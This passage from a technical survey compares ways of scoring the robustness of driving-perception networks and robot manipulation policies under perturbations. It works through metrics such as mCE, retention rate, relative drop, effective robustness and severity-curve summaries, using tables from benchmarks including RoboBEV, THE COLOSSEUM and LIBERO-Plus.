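### Driving perception and the mean resilience rate

In *RoboBEV*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2023) applied the ImageNet-C formula to networks that detect objects around a car from several camera images. They tested 26 detectors under eight corruptions at three severities. Four of the corruptions (brightness, fog, snow and motion blur) resemble those in ImageNet-C. The other four are darkness, reduced colour depth, failed cameras and missing frames.

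A detector's accuracy is its nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many objects it finds with how precisely it places and describes them. For the corruption error, Xie, Kong and colleagues use 1 − NDS as the error and a detector called DETR3D in place of AlexNet. They then add a second metric, the mean resilience rate (mRR). For corruption $i$ at severity $l$, with $N$ corruptions,

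$$\mathrm{RR}_i = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}\mathrm{NDS}_{i,l}}{3\,\mathrm{NDS}_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad \mathrm{mRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{RR}_i.$$

A detector's mRR is its average corrupted score divided by its clean score, because the clean score is the denominator for every corruption. This is a retention rate, equal to one minus the relative drop. It requires no reference model and weights every corruption equally. The last column below shows the average corrupted score, which is mRR multiplied by the clean score.

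| Detector | Clean NDS | mCE (lower is better) | mRR (higher is better) | Average corrupted NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D (reference) | 0.422 | 100.0 | 70.8 | 0.299 |
| Sparse4D | 0.544 | 100.0 | 55.0 | 0.299 |
| SOLOFusion (fusion) | 0.538 | 92.9 | 64.5 | 0.347 |
| BEVFormer-S (small) | 0.262 | 114.4 | 76.9 | 0.202 |

BEVFormer-S (small) has the best mRR of all 26 detectors, although its score on corrupted images is a third lower than DETR3D's. DETR3D and Sparse4D perform equally well on corrupted images, and their mRRs differ by 16 points only because Sparse4D is better on clean ones. Xie, Kong and colleagues publish mCE and mRR side by side, so readers can spot such cases. Across their detectors, corrupted accuracy rises almost linearly with clean accuracy, while mRR shows no clear trend.

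In *Robo3D*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the same two metrics to 34 networks that process laser scans. Most camera faults are irrelevant to laser scanners, so the team wrote a new list that includes wet ground, missing beams and interference from other cars' scanners. They used one reference network for object detection and another for segmentation, which labels every point in the scan. Some recent segmentation networks scored higher than the reference on clean scans but were less robust. *RESBev* (2026) adopts the protocol for ten corruptions, three of them deliberate attacks, at three severities.

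### Factors of variation in manipulation

Research on manipulation started from a different question, whether a robot trained on demonstrations still works when its surroundings change. In *KitchenShift*, Xing, Gupta and colleagues showed that policies trained by imitation were not robust to minor shifts in their training environment, and proposed a test protocol. *KitchenShift* varies seven factors, such as lighting, camera view and texture, across three tasks.

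In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) built Factor World, a larger simulated benchmark with 19 tasks and 11 factors. Their score for a factor is the generalisation gap, $P_T - P_F$, where $P_T$ is the success rate in the training environments and $P_F$ is the success rate with new values of factor $F$. This is the absolute drop in success rate, with no reference policy. They measure it in 100 test environments, each with a new value of the factor.

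They also tested a physical robot that had learned from more than 115,000 human demonstrations. It picked up the right object in 91.7% of trials in familiar conditions. The rate was 88.9% with new backgrounds, 83.3% with new lighting, 80.6% with new distractor objects, 52.8% with new table textures and 45.8% with new camera angles. Each new condition had 12 trials, and the percentages are consistent with two or three conditions per factor, or 24 to 36 trials. With that few trials, the small drops for background and lighting are within sampling error, but the drops for texture and camera angle are too large to be.

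For two factors at once, Xie, Lee and colleagues compare success with the harder of the two alone:

$$\frac{P_{A+B} - \min(P_A, P_B)}{\min(P_A, P_B)}.$$

In simulation, this figure lay between −6% and 6% for 16 of the 21 pairs. Adding an easier factor to a harder one usually reduced performance only slightly, and policies did better on some combinations than on the harder factor alone. Xie, Lee and colleagues conclude that researchers can study factors one at a time.

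### THE COLOSSEUM

*The Colosseum* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of changing many more factors of the scene together, 14 in all. Its 20 tasks come from RLBench, a simulated benchmark in which a motion planner can produce demonstrations automatically. The shortest tasks, such as opening a drawer, take fewer than 100 control steps, while emptying a dishwasher can take more than 1,000.

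| What changes | Factors | How the values vary |
|---|---|---|
| Object the robot handles | Colour, texture, size | 20 colours, 213 textures, a size range for each task |
| Object that receives it, such as a wine rack | Colour, texture, size | As above |
| Surroundings | Light colour, table colour, table texture, wall texture, distractor objects, camera pose | Distractors from 78 object models; small random camera shifts and turns |
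| Physics | Friction, mass | Friction coefficient from 0.75 to 1.0, a mass range for each task |

The benchmark's simulator draws each value from a set or range instead of using numbered severity levels, and a factor's success rate averages over the drawn values. The ranges also depend on the task. The handled object can shrink or grow by 25% in a basketball task, but by only 5% in a hockey task.

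Every policy learns from 100 demonstrations per task without perturbations. For each task, Pumacay and colleagues run 25 episodes without perturbations, 25 for each factor that applies, and 25 with all applicable factors at once. Opening a drawer, for example, involves no receiving object, so the three receiver factors do not apply. The total is 235 test sets, or 5,875 episodes per policy, with one training seed and one evaluation seed. A factor's score is the average over its tasks, at most 500 episodes, and they compare it with success on the same tasks without perturbations. They also average the individual factors, and their leaderboard ranks policies by the percentage change in success.

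THE COLOSSEUM evaluated five policies. R3M-MLP and MVP-MLP add a small trained network to a fixed image encoder. PerAct and RVT use depth cameras to build a 3D model of the scene. VoxPoser plans movements with a language model and needs no robot training. Success fell by 30% to 50% under the individual factors and by at least 75% with all factors together. PerAct and RVT generally performed better and were more robust than the two image-based policies. They were robust to camera movement because they rebuild the scene from depth data before acting.

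With all factors active, PerAct's success was 6.4%, which is 28.1 points below its clean rate and less than a fifth of it. This is consistent with the earlier result on pairs. If losses multiplied, a loss of 11% on each of 14 factors would leave about 20% of clean success, and effects that small are hard to see in a pair. The test with all factors measures their joint effect but cannot show which ones caused the failures. Training PerAct on demonstrations with all factors active recovered 21.1 points, which still left it below its clean rate. Some of the loss therefore comes from harder tasks, not only from unfamiliar conditions.

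Pumacay and colleagues also rebuilt four tasks with 3D-printed objects and compared PerAct on a physical arm with a version trained in simulation. The average $R^2$, the share of variation in one set of results explained by a linear fit to the other, was 0.614, with values from about 0.5 for camera pose to 0.94 for table colour. The tests had 30 episodes per condition and only two alternative versions of each factor, so they support the general pattern better than the figure for any single factor.

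### The LIBERO benchmarks

LIBERO-Plus combines the two lines of work. Its camera, lighting, background and layout factors resemble those of Factor World and THE COLOSSEUM. LIBERO-Plus takes the fog and most of the blurs in its sensor noise factor from ImageNet-C, but it computes its pooled total without a reference policy or clean success.

In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, a similar benchmark from 2025, for mostly applying one kind of change at a time. They also object that LIBERO-Plus sorts tasks by how many existing policies solve them, because the result depends on the policies chosen. Their benchmark has five levels, each adding a new change to those below it. They fine-tuned five policies on a new set of 2,520 human demonstrations and ran ten trials per task.

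| Level | What it adds | Average success, % | Loss from the level before, points | Loss as a share of the level before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts of objects | 39.4 | – | – |
| 2 | Larger shifts | 29.6 | 9.8 | 25% |
| 3 | Swapped positions and extra objects | 17.0 | 12.7 | 43% |
| 4 | New colours, textures, sizes and objects | 11.5 | 5.5 | 32% |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 8.2 | 3.3 | 28% |

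Wang, Zhang and colleagues call the last drop modest, and it is the smallest in percentage points, but rewording the instructions removed 28% of the remaining successes, slightly more than the larger shifts at level 2 did. The size of each loss depends partly on the order of the changes, and this design cannot show how much rewording alone would reduce success.

*LIBERO-MOR* is the closest to ImageNet-C in layout. It has 22 perturbations, each at three numbered severities, and several share a name with an ImageNet-C corruption, including Gaussian noise, motion blur and brightness. *LIBERO-MOR* runs 200 episodes for each perturbation and severity, and another 200 clean ones with the same tasks and seeds. It reports the clean rate, the perturbed rate, the absolute drop and the ratio

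$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{\text{success rate over all perturbed episodes}}{\text{clean success rate}}.$$

Every perturbation has the same number of episodes, so this is the mRR formula from driving with success rates in place of detection scores. The abbreviation is also the same, though here it stands for relative robustness. The paper cites neither ImageNet-C nor the two driving benchmarks, so the formula does not appear to come from them. Ten of the 22 perturbations affect the camera image or the scene's light, which gives vision 45% of the total weight, compared with 9% for changes to objects in the scene.

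### Which benchmark uses which score

| Benchmark | Normalisation | Severity | Combining factors | Size of one cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RobustNav* | None; success rate and SPL | Strongest level only | Reported separately | About 1,100 episodes |
| *RoboBEV* | mCE with DETR3D as reference; mRR | Three levels, summed | Equal-weight mean | About 6,000 frames |
| *Robo3D* | mCE with one reference per task; mRR | Three levels, summed | Equal-weight mean | About 3,800 to 6,000 scans |
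| Factor World | Absolute drop | Random values within a range | Separately, and in pairs | 100 environments; 12 trials per condition on the physical robot |
| THE COLOSSEUM | Success rate and percentage change from clean | Random values within a range | Mean over factors, and a test with all at once | 25 episodes per task and factor |
| LIBERO-Plus | None | Pooled | Pooled mean | 1,076 to 1,601 tasks per factor |
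| LIBERO-X | None | Five cumulative levels | Added one after another | 10 trials per task |
| *LIBERO-MOR* | Absolute drop and retention rate | Three levels, averaged | Equal-weight mean of 22 perturbations | 200 episodes |

None of the five manipulation benchmarks in the table uses a true mCE, which appears only in the two driving benchmarks. Manipulation benchmarks usually divide by the policy's own clean success instead.

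### What changes when the model controls a robot

A classifier's mistake on one photograph does not affect the next, but a policy works in a closed loop, where each action changes what the camera sees next. A small error can therefore carry the arm into positions that never appeared in training. If a policy makes 100 decisions in an episode and each has a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable error, it succeeds in $0.995^{100}$, or about 61%, of episodes. If a perturbation doubles that chance to 1%, success falls to 37%. Over 300 decisions, the same doubling reduces success from 22% to 5%. Policies therefore tend to look less robust on longer tasks, even if the perturbation harms each decision equally. The five policies in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' tests had success rates near zero on tasks with three or more steps.

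The loop can also help, because a policy that misreads one image receives another a moment later, but a time limit reduces this benefit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues allow 1.1 times the average human completion time. Success rose substantially when they extended the limit from 1.0 to 1.1 times, and levelled off beyond 1.3. A perturbation that only slows a policy, as a moved camera slowed π0.5 in tests by Higham and colleagues, can turn successes into failures under a strict limit.

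Replacing error with success changes how strong policies score. If a policy's success rate falls from 95% to 90%, it keeps about 95% of its successes but fails twice as often. If another policy's falls from 50% to 45%, it keeps 90% of its successes and fails only 10% more often. The first policy is therefore more robust by retention rate but less robust by relative increase in failures. ImageNet-C's relative CE uses the rise in error in percentage points, which is five for both.

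A reference policy would also be harder to share than AlexNet. Anyone can reuse AlexNet's published errors because the corrupted image files are fixed. Robot results depend on the simulator, the checkpoint and the software that connects the policy to the robot, and the two published camera results for VLANeXt differ by 26 points. Comparing a policy with its own clean success in the same run avoids most of this problem. But the score then loses the adjustment for difficulty that Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted, because a policy's clean success is the same for every factor.

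Robot evaluations also use much smaller samples. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so the standard error of the error rate on one corrupted version is at most 0.22 percentage points. The standard error of a success rate can reach 3.5 points for a LIBERO-MOR cell, which has 200 episodes, and 10 points for a single COLOSSEUM test set, which has 25. A mean over many cells is more precise, but when a score is based on the worst cell, that cell will often be the worst only by chance.

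Many robot factors are not image corruptions. Blurring a photograph of a dog leaves the correct label unchanged. Pumacay and colleagues similarly assume that all their factors change the scene but not the right action for a given observation. This assumption suits a change in table colour better than a change in object mass, since a heavier object can look the same but need a firmer grip. A new starting pose requires a different movement from the first step onward. Delayed commands, which left the seven policies in *LIBERO-MOR* with an average of 47.7% of their clean success, have no counterpart in image classification.

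Some perturbations also remove information that the task requires. At the highest severity of its ambiguous instructions, *LIBERO-MOR* deletes each descriptive detail and spatial relation with 92% probability but keeps the same test for success. If two bowls are on the table and the instruction no longer identifies one, even a perfect policy has to guess. ImageNet-C reduces the weight of such cases by dividing by AlexNet's errors, whereas a retention rate counts them in full.

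## Drop relative to clean success

A policy can rank first on drop relative to clean success even if it does worse than its rivals both with and without perturbations.

### Absolute drop, relative drop and retention rate

Let $c$ be a policy's clean success and $s$ its success under perturbation. The absolute drop $D$, the relative drop $d$ and the retention rate $R$ are

$$D = c - s, \qquad d = \frac{c-s}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{s}{c} = 1 - d.$$

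Since $s = c - D = cR$, a reader who knows only the drop cannot work out how often the policy succeeds.

If a policy succeeds in 80% of clean episodes and 60% of episodes with bad lighting, the absolute drop is 20 points, or 200 more failures in every 1,000 attempts. The relative drop is 25%, the share of clean successes lost. Someone choosing a policy for a badly lit place needs the perturbed success rate, 60%, because it measures how well the policy works there. The drops are more useful for understanding how the lighting affects the policy.

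When one policy attempts the same tasks under every factor, clean success $c$ is constant, so all three measures rank the factors in the same order. The measures can rank policies differently, however. If two policies have equal perturbed success, the one with lower clean success has the smaller drop by either definition, as with the driving detectors DETR3D and Sparse4D. A training change that raises clean success without changing perturbed success therefore makes both drops larger.

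### A ranking reversal in LIBERO-Plus

The first results table of Fei and colleagues gives clean success and seven factor rates for ten policies on the candidate tasks, before the selection. The candidate tasks are divided equally among the factors, so the equal-weight mean equals the pooled mean. The last four columns below are calculated from the published rates.

| Policy | Clean success | Mean perturbed success | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Retention rate |
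|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 72.9 | 24.2 | 24.9% | 75.1% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 72.0 | 25.5 | 26.2% | 73.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT_m | 97.6 | 71.0 | 26.6 | 27.3% | 72.7% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 26.3% | 73.7% |

π0-FAST has the smallest absolute drop of these four policies, and of all ten, but the lowest perturbed success of the four. Compared with OpenVLA-OFT, it starts 11.6 points lower and ends 9.9 points lower, so it loses 1.7 points less on the way down. In general, a policy with lower perturbed success wins on absolute drop whenever its deficit in clean success is larger still.

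Relative drop corrects part of this. It puts π0-FAST behind OpenVLA-OFT and level with RIPT-VLA, but still ahead of OpenVLA-OFT_m, whose success rate under perturbation is 7.9 points higher. π0-FAST has 87.6% of OpenVLA-OFT_m's clean success rate and 88.8% of its perturbed success rate, so its relative drop is slightly smaller.

Someone deploying a robot has no reason to prefer π0-FAST here. If a fraction $q$ of episodes is perturbed, with the seven factors equally common, expected success is $(1-q)c + qs$. OpenVLA-OFT has higher $c$ and $s$, so its expected success is higher for every $q$. In 1,000 perturbed attempts, π0-FAST would fail about 370 times and OpenVLA-OFT about 271 times.

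The same effect appears within a single factor, sensor noise. π0-FAST succeeds in 75.8% of noisy episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 76.7%, but their absolute drops are 9.7 and 20.4 points. The drops differ almost entirely because the policies' clean success rates differ. Under camera changes, however, π0-FAST does succeed more often, at 66.4% against 59.7%.

The drops are also less certain than the success rates, because each combines the sampling error of two measurements. If the clean rates come from the usual 2,000 LIBERO episodes, the standard error of π0-FAST's absolute drop is about 0.9 points, mostly from the clean test. Its absolute drop is 1.7 points smaller than OpenVLA-OFT's, which is then less than two standard errors of the difference. Its relative drop is one point smaller than OpenVLA-OFT_m's, which is about one standard error. The 9.9-point gap in perturbed success is more than 15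 standard errors.

On the 10,030 tasks that Fei and colleagues kept, π0-FAST moves up further. With the published pooled totals and the same clean rates, its absolute drop is 23.9 points against 27.5 for OpenVLA-OFT, and its relative drop is also smaller, at 28.0% against 28.3%. With equal factor weights on those tasks, OpenVLA-OFT again has the smaller relative drop, at 26.5% against 26.9%. These differences are too small for relative drop to distinguish the two policies reliably, even though OpenVLA-OFT succeeds about eight points more often on the same tasks.

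### Percentage change as a leaderboard rule

Pumacay and colleagues based the official ranking of THE COLOSSEUM on this kind of comparison. Its leaderboard uses the percentage change, which is the relative drop with its sign reversed.

The paper's per-task results show how this rule treats weak policies. The averages and changes below are calculated from those results for two factors that apply to all 20 tasks.

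| Policy | Clean success | With distractor objects | Change | With moved cameras | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVT | 43.6 | 18.8 | −57% | 42.2 | −3% |
| PerAct | 34.5 | 27.1 | −21% | 36.3 | +5% |
| VoxPoser | 5.4 | 6.9 | +27% | 6.2 | +15% |
| MVP-MLP | 3.4 | 3.8 | +12% | 2.6 | −24% |
| R3M-MLP | 2.9 | 1.6 | −45% | 0.8 | −72% |

VoxPoser has the best percentage change in both cases, although it succeeded on only two of the 20 tasks. It was not one of the four leaderboard baselines, but under the leaderboard's rule it would rank above PerAct, which succeeds about four times as often with distractors. With all factors active, VoxPoser's average success rate rises from 5.4% to 6.0%, while PerAct's falls from 34.5% to 6.4% according to the paper's text, or to 7.2% according to its per-task results. The two policies end up with similar success rates, but their percentage changes differ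 by about 90 points.

Pumacay and colleagues describe VoxPoser as generalising well on the two tasks it can do, and the results support that. A percentage change averaged over the whole benchmark doesn't show that this applies to only two tasks, because the 18 tasks on which VoxPoser always fails add zero to both the numerator and the denominator.

The percentage change is undefined when all of a policy's clean success rates are zero. Pumacay and colleagues report friction changes for four tasks, and the two image-based policies, R3M-MLP and MVP-MLP, never succeeded on any of them, with or without the change. They mark such cells as undefined and call the two policies' results on physical changes inconclusive. That is accurate in a chart, but a leaderboard needs a rule for these cells. Leaving them out helps a policy that fails everywhere, and counting them as no change helps it even more.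 Perturbed success avoids the problem because such a policy scores zero.

A drop can also be negative. In tests on a physical robot, changing the size of the handled object raised PerAct's success by 4.34%, and changing its colour cut success by 82.6%. Both figures fit a number of clean successes that is a multiple of 23, since 1/23 is 4.35% and 19/23 is 82.6%. If PerAct succeeded in 23 of 30 clean episodes, the improvement would be one extra success. That would not be evidence that odd-sized objects are easier to handle, but it would still improve the policy's score in a ranking by average change.

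### Small denominators and averages of ratios

The retention rate divides one noisy number by another. For $n$ perturbed and $m$ clean episodes, all independent, its standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(R) \approx R\,\sqrt{\frac{1-s}{n\,s} + \frac{1-c}{m\,c}}.$$

With 25 clean and 25 perturbed episodes, a policy whose success rate falls from 90% to 60% has a retention rate of 67%, with a standard error of about 12 points. A policy that falls from 12% to 8%, or from three successes to two, has the same retention rate, but its standard error is about 58 points. The approximation used for the standard error is also poor at such low counts. A policy whose true clean success rate is 12% will fail all 25 clean episodes about 4% of the time, which leaves its retention rate undefined.

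Relative drop becomes more misleading when it is computed for each task and then averaged. Under distractors, MVP-MLP's success on closing a box fell from 40% to 8%, while its success on closing a laptop lid rose from 8% to 40%. These changes cancel in the average success rate, so the table shows only a small overall gain. Relative to clean success, however, they are −80% and +400%. The average relative change over the five tasks on which MVP-MLP had any clean success is +88%, while the ratio of the two average success rates gives +12%.

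The two calculations differ in how they weight the tasks. With $c_k$ and $R_k$ for clean success and retention rate on task $k$, and tasks of zero clean success left out,

$$\frac{\sum_k s_k}{\sum_k c_k} = \frac{\sum_k c_k R_k}{\sum_k c_k}.$$

The ratio of averages weights each task's retention rate by clean success, so tasks the policy rarely completes in clean conditions get little weight. The average of ratios weights all tasks equally, including those where the ratio is mostly noise. PerAct's relative drop under distractors is 21% by the first method and 17% by the second. Much of the gap comes from inserting a ring onto a peg, where PerAct succeeded once in 25 attempts without distractors and twice with them. If it had succeeded once in both conditions, the average of ratios would give a drop of 24%, and the ratio of averages would barely change.

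THE COLOSSEUM appears to use the ratio of averages, since it labels a cell undefined when the average clean success over the tasks is zero. An "average relative drop" is ambiguous if the paper doesn't state which calculation it used, especially for policies that fail at many tasks.

### When relative drop is the right choice

There is a good argument for relative drop. Suppose an episode succeeds exactly when the policy would have succeeded without the perturbation and the perturbation does not spoil the attempt. If the perturbation spares an attempt with the same probability $q$ on every task, perturbed success is $s = cq$. The retention rate is then exactly $q$, which measures the harm done by the perturbation regardless of the policy's general skill. The absolute drop is $c(1-q)$, which is smaller for weaker policies even when the perturbation harms all of them equally. With $q = 0.75$,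 the absolute drop would be 24.3 points for a policy with OpenVLA-OFT's clean success rate and 21.4 points for one with π0-FAST's.

The results of Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, show the advantage of relative drop over absolute drop. They tested two VLAs on LIBERO's suite of long tasks with black horizontal lines covering half of the camera image. Success fell from 90% to 2% for π0.5 and from 43% to zero for SmolVLA, a weaker policy. SmolVLA's absolute drop is 43 points against 88 for π0.5, which makes it look twice as robust. Its relative drop is 100% against 97.8% for π0.5, which correctly shows that both policies have stopped working. The paper reports both the success rate and the relative drop for every corruption, so readers can see where a large percentage comes from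 a small base.

The model with a constant $q$ assumes that a perturbation never turns a failure into a success. In THE COLOSSEUM's per-task results, PerAct opened a drawer in 28% of clean episodes and in 80% of episodes with a new table colour. Noise or an easier scene may explain part of the increase, but a retention rate of 286% can't be a probability. The model also fails if the clean successes are the easy cases. A policy that solves only the easiest tasks may keep those successes under perturbation and have a higher retention rate than a policy that also solves harder ones.

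*When Absolute State Fails*, a 2026 comparison of ways to encode a robot's own position, reports that the best policy fell from 50% success in familiar conditions to 25% in unfamiliar ones, while another stayed at 20% in both. The second policy has no relative drop, yet it succeeds less often in both conditions. All the rates are multiples of 5%, consistent with 20 episodes each, so even the absence of a drop is uncertain. When the same episodes were graded for partial progress, the best policy lost 11% instead of half, since many of its failed attempts still got part of the way. A relative drop therefore depends on which outcomes score zero as well as on the policy.

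Using the same denominator for every version of a policy keeps the percentage and avoids the reversal. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues did this when they put an image-repair network in front of each VLA. On Meta-World, another simulated benchmark, SmolVLA succeeded in 58% of clean episodes and in 33% with a black square over the centre of the image. With the repair network, the rates were 47% and 40.6%. They calculate both losses relative to the original 58%, which gives 43% without repair and 30% with it. Relative to its own clean rate, the repaired version would have lost only 14%, partly because the repair network had lowered its clean success by 11 points. A common denominator always ranks the versions by perturbed success, since dividing every rate by the same number cannot change their order.

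### Policies with nearly perfect clean success

The choice of measure matters less as clean success approaches 100%, because then $D$, $d$ and $1-s$ are nearly equal. *EffectWAM* (2026) reports 99.2% success on clean LIBERO and 93.1% on LIBERO-Plus, an absolute drop of 6.1 points and a relative drop of 6.1%.

*OA-WAM* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports clean and LIBERO-Plus results for its own policy and ten published ones. OA-WAM and several of the others are world action models, which predict future observations along with the robot's actions. The drops are calculated from the two success rates. The results come from different papers, so their protocols may differ.

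| Policy | Clean LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OA-WAM | 99.0 | 90.5 | 8.5 | 8.6% |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 85.7 | 11.2 | 11.6% |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 98.9 | 84.8 | 14.1 | 14.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 82.2 | 16.3 | 16.5% |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2 | 79.5 | 17.7 | 18.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.6 | 27.5 | 28.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 69.5 | 29.0 | 29.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 86.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 23.3% |
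| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 28.0% |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6 | 51.5 | 46.1 | 47.2% |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 42.9 | 52.3 | 54.9% |

The rows are ordered by success on LIBERO-Plus. Under a ranking by either drop, GR00T N1.5 and π0-FAST, the only two policies with clean success below 90%, move above OpenVLA-OFT and LingBot-VA. The other nine policies stay in the same order relative to one another. Reversals remain likely on harder benchmarks and on physical robots, where clean success still varies widely.

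### Effective robustness

Image classification researchers ran into the same difficulty and found a more careful way to account for clean accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one classifier that falls from 80% to 75% accuracy on a changed test set and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the changed images, even though its accuracy dropped by 14 points rather than 5. The paper treats clean accuracy as a confounder and compares each classifier's accuracy on the changed images with the accuracy predicted from its clean accuracy.

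To do this, one plots accuracy on the changed test against clean accuracy for many ordinary classifiers and fits a trend $\beta$. The effective robustness of a classifier is its distance above the trend:

$$\rho = s - \beta(c).$$

A classifier on the trend has an effective robustness of zero, however large its drop. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models and fitted $\beta$ to the 78 that had standard training and no special robustness method. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set, the trend explained almost all the variation among these 78. Most models trained with methods meant to improve robustness were on or near the trend, so their gains on changed images were about what their better clean accuracy predicted. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, and the best of these were only one or two percentage points above the trend on ImageNetV2.

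Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similar trends for many other kinds of change. The trends are close to straight lines when accuracies are plotted on a probit scale, which converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% about 1, and 97.7% about 2) and so spreads out values near 0 and 100%. Each fit used between 39 and 1,060 models, and most had an $R^2$ above 0.94. The task closest to robotics, estimating the pose of household objects under new lighting and textures, had an $R^2$ of 0.975 across 39 models.

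In Miller and colleagues' theoretical model, the expected drop varies with clean accuracy, so no fixed drop can count as normal. For a simple two-class problem, they prove that the probit of shifted accuracy is nearly proportional to the probit of clean accuracy, with a constant that depends on how much the shift weakens the signal and strengthens the noise. With a constant of 0.7, which they use in a simulation, classifiers with clean accuracies of 99%, 90% and 60% would fall to about 95%, 82% and 57%. All three lie exactly on the trend, but their absolute drops are about 4, 8 and 3 points, and their relative drops are about 4%, 9% and 5%.

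A training method can raise a model's effective robustness by lowering its clean accuracy more than its accuracy on changed images. Taori and colleagues found this with adversarially trained networks, which learn from deliberately manipulated images. On a test of small changes between video frames, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ones based on ResNet-50 were 8.5 points less accurate on the changed frames than the same network without adversarial training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the difference in accuracy on the changed test between a model and the version without the robustness method. This is a different measure from relative drop and from ImageNet-C's relative mCE. They consider a method useful only if both effective and relative robustness are positive.

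### Too few policies for a reliable trend

Applying effective robustness to manipulation requires enough policies whose clean success varies widely. The ten policies in the first LIBERO-Plus table range from 76.5% to 97.6%. A straight line fitted to their clean and mean perturbed success on the probit scale has an $R^2$ of 0.74. By this fit, a policy with π0-FAST's clean success should reach 36% under perturbation. π0-FAST reaches 63%, so its effective robustness is 27 points, compared with 4 for OpenVLA-OFT, the next best. Fitting only the other nine policies raises the $R^2$ to 0.95.

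The line rests on few independent observations, so it is weaker evidence for π0-FAST than it looks. OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, its two variants and RIPT-VLA all descend from the same model, which leaves about half as many separate designs as points. The policies at the low end, OpenVLA, WorldVLA and NORA, use only the fixed camera, which hurts them badly when the testers move it or change the lighting. The clean success of π0-FAST is low mainly because of the long tasks, where Liu and colleagues report 60.2%, compared with 96.4%, 96.8% and 88.6% on the other three suites. A policy that is good at three suites and poor at one may not respond to a moved camera in the same way as a policy that is mediocre at all four. Comparing policies separately on each suite would deal with this better than any trend across averages.

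The trend nearly disappears for the newer policies. The same kind of line, fitted to the ten published policies that Liu and colleagues collected, has an $R^2$ of 0.19. At OA-WAM's clean success, it predicts 78% on LIBERO-Plus, with a range of roughly 62% to 89% for one standard error either way. OA-WAM's actual success is 90.5%, which is 12.5 points, or about 1.2 standard errors, above the line. This gap is too small to show that OA-WAM is more robust than its clean success implies, although it has the highest perturbed success in the table.

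Miller and colleagues found a similar case in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on a new one. They also found that pretraining on other data can move models to a different trend. VLAs differ greatly in their pretraining data, so one line probably wouldn't fit them all, even with hundreds of models.

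In the image experiments, stopping training early or using less training data moved a model along the line. Robotics groups could test whether the same holds for policies by evaluating early checkpoints, or versions trained on fewer demonstrations. This would add points below 95% clean success without requiring new policy designs. Each point would require 10,030 episodes on LIBERO-Plus, plus a clean test. Until someone has done this, effective robustness for manipulation policies depends too much on which policies are in the fit, and publishing clean and perturbed success side by side is safer.

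## Success plotted against severity

The drop from clean success compares a policy's success rate without perturbation to its success rate under perturbation, which is usually averaged over several severities. Plotting success against severity shows whether a policy gets gradually worse, maintains its success rate up to a point and then fails, or fails at the mildest perturbation. Benchmarks need to rank policies, so researchers reduce the curve to a single number, but the common ways of doing this can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

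### Five numbers from one curve

To build a severity curve, testers pick one factor, run the same tasks at $K$ increasing severity levels and plot the success rate at each. Let $x_v$ be the position of level $v$ on the horizontal axis and $s_v$ the success rate there. The clean test gives the starting point, with $x_0 = 0$ and $s_0 = c$.

The simplest summary is the mean over levels, which ImageNet-C uses within its corruption error:

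$$M = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{v=1}^{K} s_v.$$

The area under the curve joins neighbouring points with straight lines. Dividing by the length of the axis turns it into an average success rate:

$$A = \frac{1}{x_K}\sum_{v=1}^{K}(x_v - x_{v-1})\,\frac{s_{v-1}+s_v}{2}.$$

The half-success severity $h$ is the strength at which success falls to half its clean value. If $v$ is the first level with $s_v \le c/2$, a straight line from the level before gives

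$$h = x_{v-1} + (x_v - x_{v-1})\,\frac{s_{v-1} - c/2}{s_{v-1} - s_v}.$$

The slope $b$ of the best-fitting straight line through the perturbed levels measures how fast success falls. With $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{s}$ for the averages over those levels,

$$b = \frac{\sum_v (x_v - \bar{x})(s_v - \bar{s})}{\sum_v (x_v - \bar{x})^2},$$

which is simply $(s_3 - s_1)/2$ for three equally spaced levels. The fifth summary is $s_K$, success at the strongest level.

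*LIBERO-MOR* includes a typing-error perturbation that randomly deletes, inserts or replaces characters in the instruction, with a probability of 3%, 10% or 24% per character. As this probability rises, the success rate of TBD-VLA, a policy that fills in action tokens block by block, goes from above UniVLA's to below it.

| Success rate, % | Clean | Level 1 (3%) | Level 2 (10%) | Level 3 (24%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
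| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 62.0 | 44.0 | 24.5 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 32.5 |

The formulas give the following results:

| Summary | TBD-VLA | UniVLA | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over levels | 43.5 | 40.8 | TBD-VLA |
| Area, levels equally spaced | 55.3 | 48.6 | TBD-VLA |
| Area, levels placed by share of characters | 45.3 | 41.8 | TBD-VLA |
| Half-success severity, in levels | 1.79 | 1.87 | UniVLA |
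| Slope, points per level | −18.8 | −10.0 | UniVLA |
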